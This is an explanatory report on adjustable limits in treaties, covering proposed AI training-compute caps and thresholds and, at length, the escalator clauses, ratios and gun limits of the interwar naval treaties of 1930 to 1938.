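# Adjustable AI caps: escalator clauses, falling compute thresholds and limits that loosen with safety

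## Caps, thresholds and the ways they can change

An adjustable cap is an upper limit in a treaty or law that changes under rules set in advance. States have put such rules into agreements on warships, refrigerant gases, shipping and toxic chemicals. More recently, researchers and AI developers have proposed them for AI, where a limit written today may be out of date within a year or two.

A fixed limit can stop serving its purpose as conditions change. As training methods improve, developers can train more capable AI models with the same amount of computation, so a cap on training computation that once kept models well short of dangerous abilities eventually allows models that have them. Similarly, under an arms treaty, a navy that was large enough when its government signed may be too small once a state outside the treaty starts building warships.

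The parties can always renegotiate, but renegotiation is slow. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission targets for developed countries, and in 2012 its parties adopted the Doha Amendment, which set new targets for 2013 to 2020. According to UNFCCC, the secretariat of the UN climate convention, those targets would become legally binding only once the amendment was in force, which required acceptances from 144 states. Climate Home News reported in *Nigeria, Jamaica bring closure to the Kyoto Protocol era, in last-minute dash* (2020) that Nigeria supplied the 144th hours before the deadline. The amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the eight-year period it governed.

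### What a compute limit measures

A cap is an agreed upper limit on what a party may build, own or do. A threshold is a measured level above which an activity is banned, licensed or monitored. A threshold that triggers a ban works as a cap, but one that triggers only a duty to report doesn't limit the activity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses both. It would ban training runs above one level of computation, require approval and monitoring for runs between that level and one a hundred times lower, and leave smaller runs alone.

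They state those levels as 10²⁴ and 10²² FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are additions and multiplications on numbers with a fractional part. To train a model, a developer runs a great deal of data through it and adjusts its numerical settings, or parameters, along the way. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes, whereas a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the NVIDIA A100, a chip that performs 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need about 5,300 A100s running for a week.

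Limits on hardware use a different unit, the H100-equivalent, or the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100 chip. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. This threshold fits their cap on training, since 16 of these chips at full speed would need about two years to reach the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

Developers train large models in stages, and a cap has to specify which stages count. Pre-training is the first run, in which the model learns general patterns from a large body of data. Post-training is any later training, such as fine-tuning on narrower examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training. They point out that fine-tuning usually takes around 1 per cent as much compute, and that other firms repeat it many times on the same model, so regulators would have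 to keep measuring. Yet they also cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. The 1 per cent figure describes models up to mid-2024. Developers have since used far more compute for reinforcement learning, which weakens the case for leaving post-training out. Scher and colleagues give post-training its own cap of 10²³ FLOP and apply it to any further training of models that existed before the treaty.

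Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. It rises as researchers find better model designs and training methods, so a fixed compute cap allows more capable models over time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. Cheaper chips don't change the capability that 10²⁴ FLOP can produce, but they let more people afford that much compute.

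### Ordinary amendment

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the general rules for changing a treaty. Under Article 40, a state that wants to amend a treaty among many parties must notify all of them, and each has the right to take part in the decision and the negotiation. The amendment is itself an agreement, so every state has to consent to it much as it consented to the original. A signature is enough if the states meant it to be, but more often a state signs first and ratifies later. Ratification is the formal act by which a state confirms that it is bound, commonly after its parliament has approved. Between signing and ratifying, a state must refrain from acts that would defeat the agreement's purpose, but it need not yet carry the agreement out.

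Most modern treaties also set how many parties must accept an amendment. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* gives the example of the Kyoto Protocol, which requires acceptance by three-fourths of the parties. Under rules of this kind, the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the official record of many treaties, calculates the share from all parties at the time of counting. This includes states that joined after the vote on the amendment, so the number of acceptances needed can rise.

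Even when an amendment takes effect, Article 40 makes it binding only on the states that accept it. Under ordinary amendment, any party can therefore exempt itself from a lower cap and block a higher one. Suppose three states have agreed to a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP on any training run, and two of them accept an amendment lowering it to 10²⁴. Those two now owe each other the lower cap, but under Article 30 the old cap still governs their dealings with the third, which can keep training up to 10²⁵. If the amendment instead raises the cap to 10²⁶, the two that accept it still owe the third state the old limit. Any training run above 10²⁵ would breach that obligation, so the third state's refusal blocks the increase.

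A party whose limit no longer fits cannot easily withdraw. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change and it radically transforms their remaining duties. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that an AI agreement might meet this test if a state outside it gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. That seems doubtful, because researchers already discuss this possibility and negotiators aware of it could hardly call it unforeseen. Steady progress in algorithms would be an even weaker ground for withdrawal.

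These rules are only a default, however, because Article 40 begins "Unless the treaty otherwise provides", which allows treaties to adopt faster procedures. Some treaties let a majority bind everyone. Others use tacit acceptance, under which an amendment binds states unless enough of them object by a deadline. Drafters can also write the future change, or the rule that will produce it, into the treaty itself.

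### Five kinds of adjustment

An escalator clause lets a party exceed its limit when a stated event occurs, usually a build-up by an outside state. Under the London Naval Treaty of 1930, a party that judged an outside state's new warships a threat to its security could build beyond its limits after notifying the other parties.

An indexed cap is tied by formula to a measured quantity, such as algorithmic efficiency or another party's total. In 1935 Germany agreed to keep its fleet at no more than 35 per cent of the British Commonwealth's total tonnage (Foreign Office, *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs*, 1935). Once such a formula is in place, the cap changes without further decisions, but someone still has to measure the quantity it depends on.

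In a step-down schedule, the parties agree in advance when the limit will fall and by how much. The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, for example, limits developed countries' consumption of certain refrigerant gases to 90 per cent of a baseline from 2019, 60 per cent from 2024 and, after further steps, 15 per cent from 2036. Industry can plan years ahead with such a schedule, but the drafters have to guess at the outset how fast a reduction will be feasible or necessary.

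If the parties don't trust any guess at the right limit, they can delegate the decision to a technical body. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the head of that body may change a FLOP threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it.

The last kind is the relaxation condition, Finke's term for a condition that, once met, allows the parties to raise a limit. Scher and colleagues suggest, for instance, that governments might lift their restrictions after many years of successful alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

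### Four questions for any adjustment rule

Rules of the same kind can differ greatly, mostly in what triggers a change, who decides on it, what limit applies if the parties disagree, and whether the change loosens or tightens the limit.

The trigger for a change can be a date, a number, an event or a judgment. Nobody can dispute that 1 January has arrived, but the parties can easily disagree about whether AI has become safe enough for a higher cap, even though that is much closer to what they care about. Finke describes this as a trade-off between accuracy, meaning how well a condition tracks the real risk, and verifiability, meaning how plainly everyone can see that it has been met. Finke rates a fixed time limit low on accuracy and high on verifiability, and progress in preparing for advanced AI high on accuracy but only medium on verifiability. Finke puts accuracy first on the assumption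 that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Governments that feared AI less would presumably want triggers they could check.

Adjustable caps also differ in who decides on a change. The naval treaty of 1930 let each party judge for itself whether an outsider's ships endangered it. At the other extreme, Scher and colleagues would require consensus in an Executive Council that begins with two members, the United States and China, so either could stop a change. If a formula adjusts the cap, the power to decide passes in practice to whoever measures the quantity in the formula.

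The limit that applies if the parties cannot agree determines which side has to persuade the other. In the exchange of 1935, Britain accepted that Germany might ask for a review if other powers built abnormally large fleets, but the 35 per cent ratio would hold "in default of agreement to the contrary", so Germany had to persuade Britain. Finke instead proposes an AI agreement that ends after five years, by which time the parties should have settled on conditions for relaxing it. If they have not, they can agree on two more years. A government that wants the cap to end can therefore refuse to extend it. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the old thresholds stay in force if members cannot agree, which protects them from being raised. The same rule hinders an emergency tightening, because a member that dislikes it can withhold approval and wait out the thirty days.

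An escalator clause loosens a cap and a step-down schedule tightens it, but an indexed cap can move either way. Germany's allowance grew whenever Britain's fleet did. Heim and Koessler mention a compute threshold fixed at a tenth of what the largest existing model used, which would also rise as developers built bigger models, even though better algorithms were producing more capability per FLOP. They do not think the right direction is obvious. If the aim is to catch models of constant capability, rising algorithmic efficiency is a reason to lower a threshold. But it also lets small firms and universities build such models, which is a reason to raise the threshold if a regulator wants to spare them. A better understanding of which models are harmless, or a society better prepared for attacks, would also be a reason to raise it.

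### The commitment problem

Power also shifts between the parties, which creates what political scientists call a commitment problem. A state that leads today but expects to be weaker in five years has reason to distrust any bargain it makes now, because its rival, once stronger, could demand better terms or walk out, and cannot convincingly promise not to. The leader may then refuse to sign, or it may sign and attempt a breakout, abandoning the limit while it still has an advantage. With AI the margin might be small, since Finke puts American models around seven months ahead of Chinese ones and argues that, without technical means of enforcement, the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Whether an adjustment rule eases the problem depends on conditions that a formal model can state, but the naval ratio of 1935 illustrates both sides of it. Britain knew its lead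 was safe as long as Germany kept to 35 per cent, but it had to rely on Germany still wanting to do so once it was able to build more.

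## The 1930 London Naval Treaty and its escalator clause

The ratio that Britain granted Germany in 1935 was a late addition to a system of naval limits that began in Washington in 1922, when the five leading naval powers capped their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). According to the treaty text held by the National Library of New Zealand, the United States and the British Empire could each replace their capital ships up to a total of 525,000 tons, Japan up to 315,000, and France and Italy up to 175,000 each. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. Aircraft carriers had separate totals, and Japan's was again 60 per cent of the American and British figure.

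The Washington negotiators set no totals for smaller warships. The three largest naval powers tried to agree on some at Geneva in 1927 and failed, according to Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019). The Americans wanted to extend the battleship ratios to cruisers, destroyers and submarines, while Britain wanted 70 cruisers to protect its trade. Japanese planners had calculated that their navy needed 70 per cent of an enemy's strength to win in home waters, but the Washington treaty had allowed it 60 per cent.

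On 22 April 1930 the five powers signed a new treaty in London. They agreed to start no replacement battleships before the end of 1936, apart from ships that France and Italy could already have begun. Only the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan accepted Part III, which capped their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. In May the prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, admitted to the House of Commons that he had persuaded only three powers to accept reductions, as Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, shows. The text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* gives the following totals, in tons:

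| Category | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan | Japan as share of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (guns above 6.1 inches) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| All four | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 70% |

Critics in all three countries attacked these numbers. Japan's naval staff had held out for 70 per cent in heavy cruisers as well, and its chief, Admiral Katō Kanji, resigned in June 1930 after the government signed without it. British critics complained that the Admiralty had long said it needed 70 cruisers and would now have about 50. Vice-Admiral Taylor was still making this point in the Commons in 1936, according to Hansard. Some American senators suspected hidden bargains, and the Senate consented to the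 treaty in July 1930 on the express understanding that no secret documents or agreements altered its terms.

### Old ships under the limits

The totals in Part III applied only on 31 December 1936, the day the treaty expired. Until then, a navy could exceed them if it gradually disposed of the excess.

Much of that excess consisted of "over-age" ships. A destroyer became over-age 12 years after completion if construction began before 1921, and after 16 years if it began later. For most cruisers the figures were 16 and 20 years, and for submarines 13. A navy could replace an over-age ship but did not have to scrap it, and many were still useful. Sir Samuel Hoare, the minister in charge of the navy in 1936, told MPs that such ages merely gave governments an agreed statistical basis for comparing fleets (Hansard). But an old ship counted towards the total at its full tonnage, so a navy that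 filled its allowance with new ships had to give up the old ones.

The treaty exempted some existing ships, in an early form of grandfathering. It listed "special vessels" by name, from minelayers and depot ships to old cruisers and small French despatch vessels, and left them out of the tonnage totals. The American list came to 91,496 tons, the Japanese to 61,430 and the British to 49,561. With a few exceptions, any new ship built for the same work would count toward the totals, so an exemption normally lasted only as long as the ship. Large destroyers had similar protection. Those above 1,500 tons could make up no more than 16 per cent of a navy's destroyer tonnage, but a navy already over that share could keep the ones it had, as long as it built no more until it was back within the limit. Ordinary over-age destroyers and cruisers had no such protection, and in 1936 Britain wanted to keep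 some of them.

### How Article 21 worked

Britain's naval needs depended heavily on what France and Italy built, and both had stayed out of Part III. *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936), a New Zealand Herald editorial written when the clause came into use, traced the clause to the rivalry between those two countries and to British concern for the Mediterranean. Without it, Britain would have bound itself to fixed totals for six years while France and Italy remained free to build cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

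Article 21 let a party exceed its limits if new warships built by a power outside Part III materially affected its security "in the opinion of that Party". It had to notify the other two, stating how many tons it meant to add, in which categories and why, and could then make the increase without a vote or waiting period. The other two could at once make a "proportionate increase" in the same categories. All three then had to consult through diplomatic channels.

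The article did not limit the size of the increase, tie it to the amount the outsider had built, or require the party to reverse it if the outsider stopped building. The main restraint was the other members' right to make a proportionate increase. If Britain raised its destroyer total by 40,000 tons, or about 27 per cent, Japan could raise its own by the same percentage, or about 28,000 tons. A party therefore could not easily use the clause to gain on the other members.

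No court or committee could review a party's claim under the escalator clause, Article 21. In May 1936 Winston Churchill, then a backbencher, asked which tribunal would settle whether Britain had to destroy five serviceable cruisers by the end of the year. Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister for the co-ordination of defence, replied that there was no tribunal to decide on the use of Article 21, and that the treaty left the matter to governments' judgment and good faith (Hansard (1936)).

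### The notices of 1936

By then the British had chosen which ships they wanted to keep. Davis (1936), in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, reported from London on 3 February that they planned to scrap all cruisers beyond their 339,000-ton limit for the category, but to use the escalator clause to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers. Lord Stanley, a junior navy minister, told MPs in May that there were 37 of these destroyers, all more than 12 years old, in addition to the 117 completed destroyers that would remain under the 150,000-ton limit.

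The British first tried to obtain the extra tonnage by agreement. According to Hansard, Churchill objected that the clause required only notice, and Stanley answered that an agreed solution was better. On 4 June Hull, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*, thanked Britain for its friendly approach but said it would do better to invoke Article 21, and reserved the American right to exceed the limits proportionately. Hull gave no reason, but one likely attraction was that the clause already fixed what each party could do in reply, whereas a negotiated exception would have reopened the treaty's figures.

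Britain gave notice on 15 July 1936, and on 14 August the United States announced that it would use its right to match the British increase. Japan's reply, dated 31 August, was more awkward because Japan had too few old destroyers to fill its share of about 28,000 tons. According to *Old Naval Vessels*, a contemporary news report in New Zealand's Papers Past newspaper archive, Japan proposed to keep 11,059 tons of destroyers and make up most of the rest with 15,598 tons of submarines.

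Neither of the treaty's relevant articles supported this exchange. Article 21 let the other parties increase their tonnage in the category that the first party had named, and Britain had named destroyers. Article 17 allowed transfers only between light cruisers and destroyers, and only up to 10 per cent of the allowance for the category receiving the tonnage. On 10 September Washington told its ambassador in Tokyo that Japan had no legal basis for keeping submarines in place of destroyers unless it invoked Article 21 itself, according to the summary of the telegram in the U.S. State Department's *List of Papers*, an index to the diplomatic correspondence of 1936.

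Japan's keeping old submarines would have offset part of what Britain gained, because navies used destroyers to hunt submarines. *Japanese Navy*, a report in Papers Past, put the British Empire's submarines at 36 modern boats, totalling 44,769 tons, and 13 worn-out ones, which left it no surplus to match Japan's. The Foreign Office was calmer at first. According to *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State*, Sir Robert Craigie, a senior Foreign Office official, told the American ambassador on 7 September that the British did not find the practical consequences of Japan's keeping these boats very alarming.

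Meanwhile, in November, the Americans told Japan that they would use Article 17 to keep another 19,000 tons of destroyers as a transfer from their cruiser allowance. That was a tenth of 190,000 tons, the destroyer limit after the escalator increase. A tenth of the original limit would have been 15,000 tons, so the United States had apparently applied the second adjustment to the result of the first. Papers Past's *British Navy* reported that this would leave the United States with 209,000 tons of destroyers against Britain's 190,000, although the treaty had set the two navies equal and it was Britain that had asked for more.

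In December the British invoked the clause again, for five light cruisers from 1917 that they had planned in February to scrap. Hoare told the Commons on 17 December that the general international situation had deteriorated and no power would wish to scrap serviceable ships at such a time. The Americans had promised not to object, and he expected a favourable answer from Japan. When asked whether the move would affect American or Japanese building programmes, he said it might raise questions of scrapping but certainly not of building, according to Hansard.

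On the same day a Japanese diplomat told the State Department that Japan would now invoke Article 21 for its submarines, though it saw no reason to withdraw its earlier opinion. *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* records the conversation and attaches the American reply. The United States accepted Japan as the "sole judge" of whether its security required the extra tonnage, provided that Japan used Article 21, the treaty's only method for raising the limits. Japan gave formal notice on 28 December for the same 15,598 tons it had claimed in August. A day later it responded to the British cruisers by keeping one of its own, the 3,120-ton *Tsushima*. Saito informed Washington of this in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*. By 30 December the Americans had claimed proportionate increases in both cruisers and submarines, although they reportedly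 had no over-age cruisers to keep. The treaty expired the next day.

All three governments followed the procedure, but by the end they had largely dropped the condition for using it, which under Article 21 was new construction by an outside power. Hoare and the Japanese diplomat both cited the international situation without naming a foreign ship. The link to foreign construction was closer for the destroyers, since the Japanese believed that Britain was responding to submarines built in Europe. None of the three governments had much reason to challenge another's grounds when it wanted to keep old ships too.

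The episode was also an easy test because it involved existing ships and the limits had only days or months left. If Britain had invoked the clause in 1932 to build new cruisers, the United States and Japan would have had to decide whether to pay for matching ships, with years left on the treaty.

### Japan's withdrawal

Japan had decided to leave the system long before any of this. In September 1934 its foreign minister told an American diplomat that the Washington treaty should lapse in 1936 and that Japan did not intend to build a navy equal to the British or American one, according to a telegram published by the U.S. State Department. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice needed to end that treaty. Its ambassador, Saito, said in an accompanying statement that Japan wanted to end the ratio system and to abolish offensive warships or limit them as far as possible.

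The 1930 treaty required no such notice. Under Article 23, it expired on 31 December 1936, except for the rules on submarine warfare and a few provisions on aircraft carriers, and the parties had only to meet in 1935 to frame a successor. Without a successor, the limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines would lapse, so a party that disliked its share could wait for the treaty to expire.

At the conference, which opened in London on 9 December 1935, Admiral Nagano called for an end to the ratios. Japan proposed to abolish battleships and aircraft carriers and to have full parity in smaller ships. The British and Americans refused to change the ratios, and the Japanese delegation withdrew on 15 January 1936. Britain, the United States and France signed a treaty in March, without Italy. It had new escalator clauses but no limits on total tonnage.

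Britain's use of Article 21 could not have caused Japan's departure, since Britain gave its first notice six months after Japan had walked out and more than eighteen months after Japan had renounced the Washington treaty. The clause could not have satisfied Japan either, because Japan objected to the parties' relative shares. When one party raised a limit, the others could raise theirs in proportion, which kept those shares the same. The clause protected members against outsiders, but a dissatisfied member could change its position only by persuading the others at the next conference.

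The ratios only partly explain the breakdown. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, concludes that it showed how vulnerable an arms limitation system is when it covers neither all the relevant countries nor all the relevant technology. That fits Britain's difficulties better than Japan's. Japan rejected limits that covered it fully, while Britain worried about powers outside Part III and was outgrowing its own totals. During the conference the British government announced that it would raise its cruiser force from 50 to 70, 10 of them over-age. Had Japan stayed and the old limits continued, Britain would have had to renegotiate its cruiser total or invoke Article 21 on a far larger scale than five old ships, and the United States and Japan could then have claimed proportionate increases.

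## The naval agreements of 1935 and 1936 and the larger battleships of 1938

Britain had started trying to replace the old naval limits before Japan walked out, beginning with Germany. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited the German navy to 108,000 tons. In March 1935 Hitler announced an air force and brought back conscription, both of which the treaty forbade, and British officials wanted to agree on a naval figure before he broke that limit too. According to Hall, they hoped Germany would merely declare its building plans up to 1942, since they had just set fixed ratios aside in their talks with Japan. But when the talks opened on 4 June 1935, Hitler's envoy, Joachim von Ribbentrop, demanded that Britain first recognise Germany's decision to build a fleet up to 35 per cent the size of Britain's, and the British Cabinet gave in the next day.

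Admiral Chatfield, the head of the Royal Navy, had advised ministers to accept Hitler's demand for a fleet 35 per cent as large as Britain's. He argued that Germany would build that many ships with or without British consent, and that Hitler might raise the demand if Britain refused. He also reasoned that Britain could still fight Germany and Japan at once, because Japan's fleet was 64 per cent as large as Britain's and the two together would come to 99 per cent. That held only while Japan stayed at 64 per cent, and the treaties that kept it there were due to expire eighteen months later.

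Thirty-five per cent came to about 400,000 tons, nearly four times the Versailles limit. Neither Craigie of the Foreign Office nor the minister in charge of the navy thought Germany could build that much before 1942. For several years, therefore, shipyard capacity would restrain Germany more than the cap would.

### The German ratio

The two governments set out the terms in an exchange of notes on 18 June. Germany was allowed 35 per cent of the British Commonwealth's treaty tonnage while treaties limited the Commonwealth's fleets, and 35 per cent of its actual tonnage after that. The ratio applied in principle to each type of ship, so if Germany wanted more of one type, it had to accept less of another. According to the Foreign Office note, Germany promised to keep to the ratio whatever other powers built, and could only ask for a review.

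For every 100,000 tons Britain built against Japan, this indexed cap let Germany add 35,000, even though Germany had no Pacific possessions to guard. Because a battleship takes several years to build, Germany also needed to know how large the British fleet would be by then. Britain therefore gave Germany forecasts of its fleet's strength at the end of 1942 and 1943, according to the British Government's *Memorandum from His Majesty's Government Replying to the German Memorandum* (1939).

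Under a separate rule for submarines, Germany had the right to as much tonnage as the whole Commonwealth, but it undertook to stay at 45 per cent of that unless a situation arose that, in its own opinion, required more. It then had to give notice and hold a "friendly discussion" with Britain before going ahead, but Britain had no veto.

Germany gave that notice on 13 December 1938, according to Hansard (1939), and claimed full equality. The Soviet submarine fleet was a plausible reason. *Naval Strength* (Waikato Times, 1938) estimated it at 150 boats, against 43 for Britain and 41 for Germany, more than half of them small. At the end of the month Vice-Admiral Cunningham led a British mission to Berlin. The communiqué described a most friendly atmosphere and promised a written German reply, according to *German Naval Plans*, a report in the Papers Past archive. Germany was also claiming more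 cruisers with 8-inch guns. *Reasons for German Naval Activity*, in the same archive, concluded that the mission had apparently failed to dissuade the Germans.

On 27 April 1939 Germany denounced the whole agreement. Hansard records that Chamberlain, by then prime minister, confirmed to MPs that Germany had not consulted Britain first. The German Government (1939) gave a political reason in its memorandum, writing that it had offered the ratio in the conviction that the two countries would never fight again, and that Britain had destroyed that basis by preparing to oppose Germany in any European war. In the preceding weeks, after Germany absorbed new territory, Britain had promised to defend several smaller countries against attack.

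The British Government answered in June that both sides had called the ratio permanent and that neither could end or change it alone. The notes allowed a general change only if other powers' building upset the naval balance, and Germany had not alleged that. Britain then cancelled its forecasts and asked how Germany would ensure that neither side could leave a new agreement without the other's consent.

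The British had the stronger legal argument, but the notes gave them no remedy. Both of the agreement's adjustment rules dealt with naval events, while Germany left over a political quarrel. The timing of Germany's departure also fits the commitment problem. In January 1939 Hitler approved the Z Plan, a programme for a fleet much larger than 35 per cent of Britain's, and from then on the ratio was an obstacle to his plans.

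### The treaty of 1936

In the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* of 25 March 1936, Britain, the United States and France kept only what negotiators called qualitative limits, which cap the size and guns of each ship. A battleship could displace no more than 35,000 tons and carry no gun larger than 14 inches. Aircraft carriers were limited to 23,000 tons and submarines to 2,000, and none of the three countries could start building a cruiser with 8-inch guns before 1943. The tonnages are standard displacement, the weight of a ship with its crew, ammunition and stores but without fuel.

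The parties also had to send one another their building programmes in the first four months of each year, and to give every ship's dimensions, speed and guns at least four months before laying the keel. A navy could thus learn of a rival's ship in time to change its own plans, provided that the details were true, but the treaty had no inspections to check them.

The limits were to last until the end of 1942. Several clauses let the parties depart from them earlier, each for a different reason:

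| Clause | What sets it off | What a party may then do | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | A Washington treaty power does not accept 14-inch guns by 1 April 1937 at the latest | Use guns of up to 16 inches | None |
| Article 6 | Any power's cruiser building affects a party's security, in that party's opinion | Build cruisers of up to 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns | None beyond the usual notice |
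| Article 24 | The party is at war | Suspend any or all of its obligations | None |
| Article 25 | An outside power authorises, builds or acquires a ship over the limits | Exceed the limits on size and guns, and change its building programme | Three months of talks |
| Article 26 | Any other change of circumstances affects a party's security, in that party's opinion | Change its building programme for the year | Three months of talks |

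Under the 1930 escalator clause a party could start building as soon as it had given notice. Article 25 instead required the parties to spend three months trying to keep the departure as small as possible. If they failed, every party, including those that had not asked for it, was free of the size limits until the treaty expired. A government that wanted very large ships could therefore wait out the talks unless the others persuaded it to accept a limit.

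A party could invoke Article 25 only after an outside power had authorised, built or acquired a ship over the limits, though it could then judge for itself how far it needed to exceed them. Article 26 had a much looser trigger but allowed much less. A party that used it could add ships or change the order in which it built them, but each ship still had to stay within 35,000 tons. The party also could not cite another member's building within the limits as its reason, so members could not use the clause against one another.

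### The 14-inch gun

The gun limit in Article 4 could change without new talks. It was 14 inches if all five powers that had signed the Washington treaty accepted it in time, and 16 inches otherwise. In practice the outcome depended on Japan. By January 1937 Britain could tell the Japanese that every other major naval power had agreed, with an exception for two Soviet ships, according to Hull in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*. Japan replied that it opposed any limit on the quality of ships without one on their number, Hull reported later that month. It formally declined on 27 March, according to Hansard (1937), and the limit became 16 inches.

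The British got little from this. They had already laid down two battleships of the King George V class, with 14-inch guns, and hoped to give the ships of their 1937 programme 16-inch guns if Japan refused. But they had to order the guns and turrets for those ships by late 1936, and Japanese diplomats would not commit themselves before then. The historian Matthew Wright, writing for the naval history site Navy General Board, explains that this forced Britain to repeat the earlier design three times. All five ships of the class carried 14-inch guns, although the treaty allowed larger ones before any was finished.

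British officials gave a different explanation at the time. According to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Naval Gun Limitation* (1937), in March 1937 they considered their new quick-firing 14-inch gun so efficient that Britain would keep it whatever Japan decided. By then the guns were on order, so the officials had little choice but to defend them.

The Americans had more time. In June 1937, with two battleships funded, they asked the other four Washington powers whether they would keep to 14-inch guns anyway. Hull said President Roosevelt would regret having to choose larger guns but must decide soon. The Otago Daily Times' *Gun Calibres* (1937) reported that Japan refused again. The Americans then gave the two ships, the North Carolina class, 16-inch guns. The designers had planned turrets that could hold either four 14-inch guns or three 16-inch ones, but the armour was still designed to stop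 14-inch shells. In the South Dakota class that followed, the Americans fitted 16-inch guns and armour to match within 35,000 tons, but gave up some speed.

The Article 4 rule worked as its drafters intended, and nobody disputed the outcome. However, its deadline came after Britain had to order its guns and before the United States had to, so the two allies built different battleships under the same rule.

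### The escalation of 1938

Japan was not obliged to give the treaty's members any information, and from 1937 it gave them none. By December 1936, naval attachés in Tokyo were already guessing that it might build battleships of 50,000 tons. Grew (1936), in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, passed on their view, along with a British report that Japan was testing 18-inch guns. The attachés suggested that Japan might want ships of that size because they could make existing battleships obsolete, giving it the equality it had not obtained in numbers.

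Eden, the British foreign secretary, told the Commons on 7 February 1938 that there had been "persistent and cumulative reports" of oversized Japanese ships, according to Hansard (1938). Two days earlier Britain, France and the United States had each asked Japan for an assurance that the reports were false. Britain wanted the assurance by 20 February and would otherwise assume that Japan was building beyond the limits, according to the Manawatu Standard's *Text of Notes* (1938). Japan refused on 12 February and also declined to discuss future limits on size and guns, according to Hansard. Japanese naval circles held that a weaker navy had to keep its plans secret, the Waikato Times reported in *Navy Strength* (1938).

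Some Japanese officials may have wanted to avoid escalation. According to Johnson, in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*, the Japanese ambassador in London asked the Foreign Office on his own initiative what assurances would make it unnecessary. The Foreign Office replied that Japan would have to state that it was not building, and did not intend to build, ships over the limits, give its maximum tonnages and gun sizes, and warn of any change. The British were willing to give Japan similar information and to keep the figures out of Parliament, but they did not expect much, and nothing came of it.

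The three governments still had no proof that Japan was building such ships. The French told the others in March that they could not establish it with certainty. Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" and thought Article 25 open to serious objection for that reason. He preferred to use Article 26, with Japan's secrecy as the change of circumstances. The secrecy was easier to prove, but Article 26 does not allow a party to exceed the size limits, so it would have been a poor basis for larger ships. The Americans gave way, and in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, Hull proposed wording under which Japan's silence left the members no alternative but to accept the reports.

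At the end of March Britain and the United States gave notice under Article 25. France did not, and said it would keep to 35,000 tons unless another European power exceeded that limit.

The talks began on 12 April with the Americans opposed to any limit. Hull had written in March that the United States did not intend to set one while the treaty lasted. The French feared that without a ceiling the continental navies would start building larger ships, eventually in the smaller classes too. Chatfield added that Britain had separate naval agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union, and had to tell both governments what it planned to build. Kennedy reported in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* that the British argued even a high limit was better than none.

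The Americans changed their minds within three weeks. On 3 May Hull offered to accept 45,000 tons, the lowest figure the United States would consider, and to keep the 16-inch limit on guns. The British wanted about 40,000 tons. Their shipyards could not dock a ship more than 110 feet wide, and a 45,000-ton ship built to British requirements would be wider than that, according to the Navy General Board. When the British pressed for less, Hull told them to choose between 45,000 tons and complete freedom for every power.

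They signed on 30 June, as the three months ran out. Duff Cooper, the minister in charge of the navy, told the Commons that 45,000 tons was more than Britain had wanted but the lowest figure on which the parties could agree. He said Britain would not build above 40,000 tons for the present and hoped other European powers would do the same, according to Hansard. Germany signed a matching protocol the same day and the Soviet Union on 6 July. Italy joined in December, according to the official record of the *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

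The American navy already had plans for the extra tonnage. By late 1937 it had begun to think the South Dakotas too slow to work with the rest of the fleet, and by early 1938 its designers were sketching faster ships of just over 49,000 tons. This work led to the Iowa class, which followed the protocol. Britain dropped a 35,000-ton design with 16-inch guns and planned the Lion class instead, at about 40,550 tons. It laid down two in the summer of 1939 and never finished them.

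### False and missing figures

All these limits depended on tonnages that the navies reported themselves, and several were false. The usual modern figures for standard displacement, in round numbers, are as follows:

| Ship | Declared tons | Actual tons |
|---|---|---|
| *Bismarck* (German battleship) | 35,000 | 41,700 |
| *Scharnhorst* (German battleship) | 26,000 | 32,000 |
| *Admiral Hipper* (German heavy cruiser) | 10,000 | 14,000 |
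| *Littorio* (Italian battleship) | 35,000 | 40,700 |
| *Yamato* (Japanese battleship) | None | 63,000 |

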